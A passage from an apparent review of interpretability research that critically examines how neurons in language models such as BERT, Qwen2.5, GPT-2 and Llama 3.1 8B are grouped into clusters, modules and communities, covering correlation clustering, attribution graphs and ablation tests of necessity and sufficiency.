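| XLNet | 830 | 92% | 1,515 | 85% |

On the word-level tasks, the number of clusters is close to 768, the number of dimensions in one layer. Raising the threshold to 0.8 hardly changes the number, which is 758 for BERT and 771 for XLNet. This suggests that a typical cluster consists of one residual dimension at all 13 positions. Each block adds to the stream without replacing it, so a dimension's value usually changes little from one layer to the next. If so, much of the redundancy comes from how a transformer carries information forward.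 Dalvi and colleagues examined what the clusters contained only at a stricter threshold of 0.3, where about 95% of them contained units from the same layer or nearby layers.

Any set of about 800 units may also be enough for these tasks. The researchers didn't report results for a random set of that size, but they did test single layers. BERT's seventh layer, with 768 units, averaged 94.1% on the four word-level tasks, compared with 93.8% for the 792 units chosen by clustering and 93.0% for all 9,984 units.

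The threshold is also loose. With average linkage, a distance of 0.7 lets two clusters merge when the average absolute correlation between their units is only 0.3. A linear fit at that correlation explains 9% of the variance, so many of the dropped units were far from duplicates.

Most importantly, the units were shown to be redundant only for a classifier, not for the model. The researchers ran the complete model, recorded its activations, and then left most of them out of the classifier's input. Every omitted unit was still part of the model when it ran. If two units are identical and a later layer takes its input from only one of them, a classifier can do without either one, but deleting the one that the layer uses would change the model's output. To show that the model itself doesn't need 85% of these units, the researchers would have had to remove them and run the model again.

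### Modules from average activations

More recently, researchers have looked for groups of MLP neurons with a shared function. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) divided all the MLP neurons of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, into modules. They ran the models on 7,000 texts and recorded each neuron's average absolute activation over each text. They then standardised each neuron's averages to mean 0 and variance 1 across texts.

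The method divides the neurons and the texts at the same time, so that module $k$ consists of a set of neurons $U_k$ and a set of texts $S_k$. It looks for the division with the largest product of

$$\xi = \frac{\sum_k \sum_{i\in U_k,\,j\in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad B = \frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is neuron $i$'s standardised value on text $j$ and $K$ is the number of modules. The first factor is the average activation inside the modules, and the second penalises very small modules. The algorithm moves each neuron to the module that raises the product most, then does the same for each text, and repeats until nothing moves.

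With ten modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, $\xi$ was 0.70, and the neurons in each module were clearly more active on their own texts than on the others. The researchers didn't choose the neurons in advance, but some of this pattern would appear even in random data because the algorithm places each neuron where its activation is high. This effect would be small in independent noise. With about 700 texts per module, a neuron's average over one module's texts would have a standard error of about 0.04, and the highest of ten such averages would be about 0.06, far below 0.70. Shuffling the data while keeping the correlations between neurons would give a more realistic baseline.

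The choice of texts is a bigger concern. The researchers kept only texts that belonged to exactly one of seven categories, such as coding, mathematics and translation, and took equal numbers from each. This excluded texts that mixed code with mathematics, for example, so the texts were already well separated before the algorithm ran. The modules are also "decoupled" partly because the algorithm must assign each neuron to one module, even if the neuron is equally active on two kinds of text.

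A linear classifier that received only the average activation of each of 15 modules correctly categorized 82% of 1,400 held-out texts. With groups from k-means, a standard clustering method, it correctly categorized 79%, so the new method's groups were only slightly more informative. Yu and colleagues did not report the accuracy for random groups of neurons, or how removing a module affects the model.

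Averaging over a text can also group neurons that never fire on the same token. A neuron for semicolons and a neuron for indentation, for example, both have high averages on programs, so they would probably end up in the same module. That module might correspond more to a kind of text than to a computation.

### Groups of neurons for semantic roles

Selecting neurons before measuring their correlations is a clearer problem in the semantic-role study mentioned earlier. Griffiths and Musolesi took the five neurons with the largest absolute weights from each principal component that separated the roles, up to 20 neurons per layer, and measured their correlations on the same data. Neurons for the same role correlated at about 0.24, and neurons for different roles at about 0.10.

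A component with variance $\lambda$ contributes $\lambda w_i w_j$ to the covariance of two neurons with weights $w_i$ and $w_j$. Neurons for the same role probably share a component more often than neurons for different roles, which could explain part of the gap in correlation. Measuring the correlations on new text wouldn't remove this effect, because the components would still be there. A better control would be to choose neurons in the same way from components that don't separate the roles, then measure how strongly those neurons correlate.

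The groups are also weakly separated. The average correlations for same-role and different-role pairs differ by only 0.1 to 0.2, while the correlations have a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4. Many different-role pairs therefore correlate more strongly than many same-role pairs.

Ablation gives better evidence that some of these neurons matter. In GPT-2 small, setting the neurons for agents to zero lowered the score for identifying agents by 9.4 points, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. In GPT-2 medium, the drop was only 0.8 points. These tests support the choice of neurons in the smaller model, but they don't test whether the neurons work as a group. That would require comparing the effect of removing them together with the effects of removing them separately.

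Even a group that stands out clearly in a graph may have no special use. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) grouped components larger than neurons into communities in three Llama-based models, using pruning to estimate which components mattered for which skills. Fine-tuning only the community associated with a skill did not clearly improve accuracy more than fine-tuning a random set of components of the same size.

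### Linking neurons by their effect on the prediction

Shilov and colleagues built their groups from a different kind of association. They linked two neurons of Llama 3.1 8B if both often had a large influence on the same predictions, whether or not their activations were correlated. Their measure of influence for neuron $j$ on prompt $x$ is the attribution

$$s_j(x) = \left|\,a_j(x)\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y\mid x)}{\partial a_j(x)}\right|$$

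where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt and $\hat y$ is the model's most probable next token. The derivative measures how fast the log-probability of that token changes with the activation. If the activation is 4 and the derivative is 0.3, the attribution is 1.2. Setting the neuron to zero would then lower the log-probability by about 1.2, which divides the probability by about 3.3. This is only an estimate, because the derivative may change along the way. The absolute value means that neurons that oppose the top prediction count as much as those that support it.

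The researchers checked whether the measure could find the addition neurons in layer 18 described earlier. The 40 neurons with the highest average attribution included 17 of the 28 for plain addition and 14 of the 15 that matter for weekdays. Forty random neurons from that layer would include fewer than one of these neurons on average.

Half of their ten million prompts came from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical texts. They added about half a million prompts aimed at behaviours such as coding and answering quiz questions. For each prompt, they kept the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers, 150 in total. They left out the last two layers because attribution there was spread over more neurons.

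The researchers linked each pair of neurons that shared at least five prompts and had a co-firing z-score of at least 8, and weighted each link by its z-score. They then used the Leiden algorithm to divide the graph into communities at six resolutions from 32 to 1,024. For ten million prompts, an average z-score of 32 corresponds to a phi of about 0.01, and 1,024 to about 0.32, so the range covers both loose and tight groups. They pooled the communities from all six resolutions, removed the "always on" neurons and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

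### Testing a community by removing and keeping it

The researchers tested each community on ten million new prompts. They chose some or all of the layers that contain its neurons, zeroed different sets of neurons in those layers at the last token, and measured the KL divergence between the original and changed predictions. To pass the test on a prompt, a community had to meet three conditions in the same layers.

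| Test | Neurons set to zero | Required divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

The last test is needed because if the chosen layers don't matter for a prompt, removing nearly all their neurons won't change the prediction, and any community would seem sufficient.

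The clearest example is the six-neuron community described earlier, which promotes words starting with a vowel after "an". Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full community passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an". That doesn't show how often the model relies on the community after "an", so the researchers also drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without regard to the community. The community's neurons are in six layers, which have 86,016 neurons in total, including four that are always on.

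| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median divergence |
| --- | --- |
| Six random neurons | Close to 0 |
| The six community neurons | 4.99 |
| All except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the community and the always-on neurons | 0.053 |

Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing almost all the neurons in their layers, possibly because some of the other neurons favour words that don't fit after "an", and the six normally outweigh them. Removing the six had little effect on a few prompts, such as one where "to give you an" leads to "example" as part of a fixed expression.

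The six neurons aren't equally important. In a test on 100 prompts, the divergence was 4.56 when the researchers removed all six along with the other neurons in their layers. Keeping only the layer 14 neuron lowered it to 0.68, and also keeping one from layer 5 lowered it to 0.07. But the removal tests described earlier showed that the group still works without even the layer 14 neuron.

Other communities have different functions. Nine neurons help the model choose between "is" and "are" after "there". Seven neurons copy a name from earlier in the text, and without them the model replaced the file name "Delta" with the generic word "location". A community of 42 neurons supports multiplication. Two neurons in layer 29 suppress the word "fraction", which became far more probable when the researchers removed those neurons.

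### How much of the model the communities explain

On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. On 8.7% of prompts, a single community passed in at least four layers, and on 3.3%, in at least twelve. Small communities account for much of this, since limiting communities to 16 neurons still left 6.7% of prompts with a community that passed in at least one layer.

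The communities can stand in for the other MLP neurons in the chosen layers, but the attention blocks and all the other layers keep working normally. The 10.3% figure therefore doesn't mean that the communities explain 10.3% of what the model does, or that they fully explain the predictions on those prompts. For most of these prompts, one would still need to know what the rest of the model contributes.

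Because the researchers selected neurons with a strong influence on predictions, badly chosen groups might sometimes pass the tests. To measure this, they shuffled the neurons between communities within each layer, keeping each community's size and layers the same. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, the shuffled communities covered 2.9% of prompts and the real ones 9.9%. So selecting influential neurons explains some of the coverage, but most of it depends on which neurons are grouped together. Neither activation-based study has a control nearly as strong.

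The six original resolutions together covered 10.3% of prompts, while the best single resolution, 256, covered only 5.7%. Adding eight more resolutions raised the total only to 10.4%. These figures don't set a limit on how many behaviours depend on small groups of neurons, because a search with different data or another algorithm might find communities that this one missed.

The researchers used a language model to classify the 5,281 communities that explained at least ten prompts at a resolution of 256. Common phrases made up 42% of these communities. Grammar communities made up only 2.9% but accounted for 15% of the prompts explained by any classified community. The researchers warn that the labels may be wrong or too broad. The method also finds frequent, predictable behaviours most easily, which may affect the mix of types as much as the model itself does.

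The method examines only the last token of each prompt. In "2+5=", neurons at the "2" and the "5" may prepare information that attention later moves to the end, but the method can't link them to the neurons that do the addition. At each resolution, the method also assigns each neuron to only one community, even if the neuron takes part in several computations. The tests set activations to zero, which can insert false information as well as remove the original. This makes the necessity results harder to interpret than the sufficiency results, because if a prediction stays the same after tens of thousands of neurons are set to zero, any false information this inserted didn't change it either.

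### What each kind of graph can find

A graph of correlated activations and a graph of joint attributions can disagree about the same two neurons.

| Relationship between two neurons | Correlation graph | Attribution graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They respond to the same topic but rarely affect the next token | Linked | Usually not linked |
| Their activations hardly vary, but both matter on the same prompts | Not linked | Linked |
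| They represent one number jointly, with uncorrelated activations | Not linked | Can be linked |
| They fire together and cancel each other's output | Linked | Can be linked |
| They store information that later tokens use | Can be linked | Missed if only the last token counts |

Correlation is a poor way to group the addition neurons, as explained earlier, but the attribution graph did produce an eight-neuron community for addition.

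Neither graph distinguishes neurons that work together from neurons that cancel each other out. In the first section's example, neuron B's activation was always half of A's, and its output vector was −2 times A's. The derivative for B is then −2 times the derivative for A, so their attributions are the same size on every prompt. The graph would link them if they often ranked in the top five. But removing both changes nothing, so the necessity test would reject the pair.

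Shilov and colleagues partly compared the two approaches on Llama 3.1 8B. In the experiment with one million prompts, they rebuilt the communities using different ways of choosing the top five neurons in each layer.

| Score used to choose the top five neurons | Prompts covered |
| --- | --- |
| Activation × derivative | 9.94% |
| Derivative alone | 6.31% |
| Size of activation × length of output vector | 2.74% |
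| Size of activation | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation | 2.53% |
| Activation × derivative, communities shuffled | 2.91% |

Communities based on activations alone did no better than the shuffled ones. This is good evidence that a neuron's activation is a poor guide to its effect on a particular prediction. It is weaker evidence against correlation graphs, because the activation-based communities were still built from counts of how often neurons were in the top five together. A neuron with moderate activations might never enter the top five and still correlate strongly with others. The tests also measure effects on the next token, so a group with little effect on that token would score poorly even if it accurately represented the topic. A full comparison would correlate activations on the same prompts, cluster the neurons at several resolutions, and run the same three tests on the resulting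 groups.
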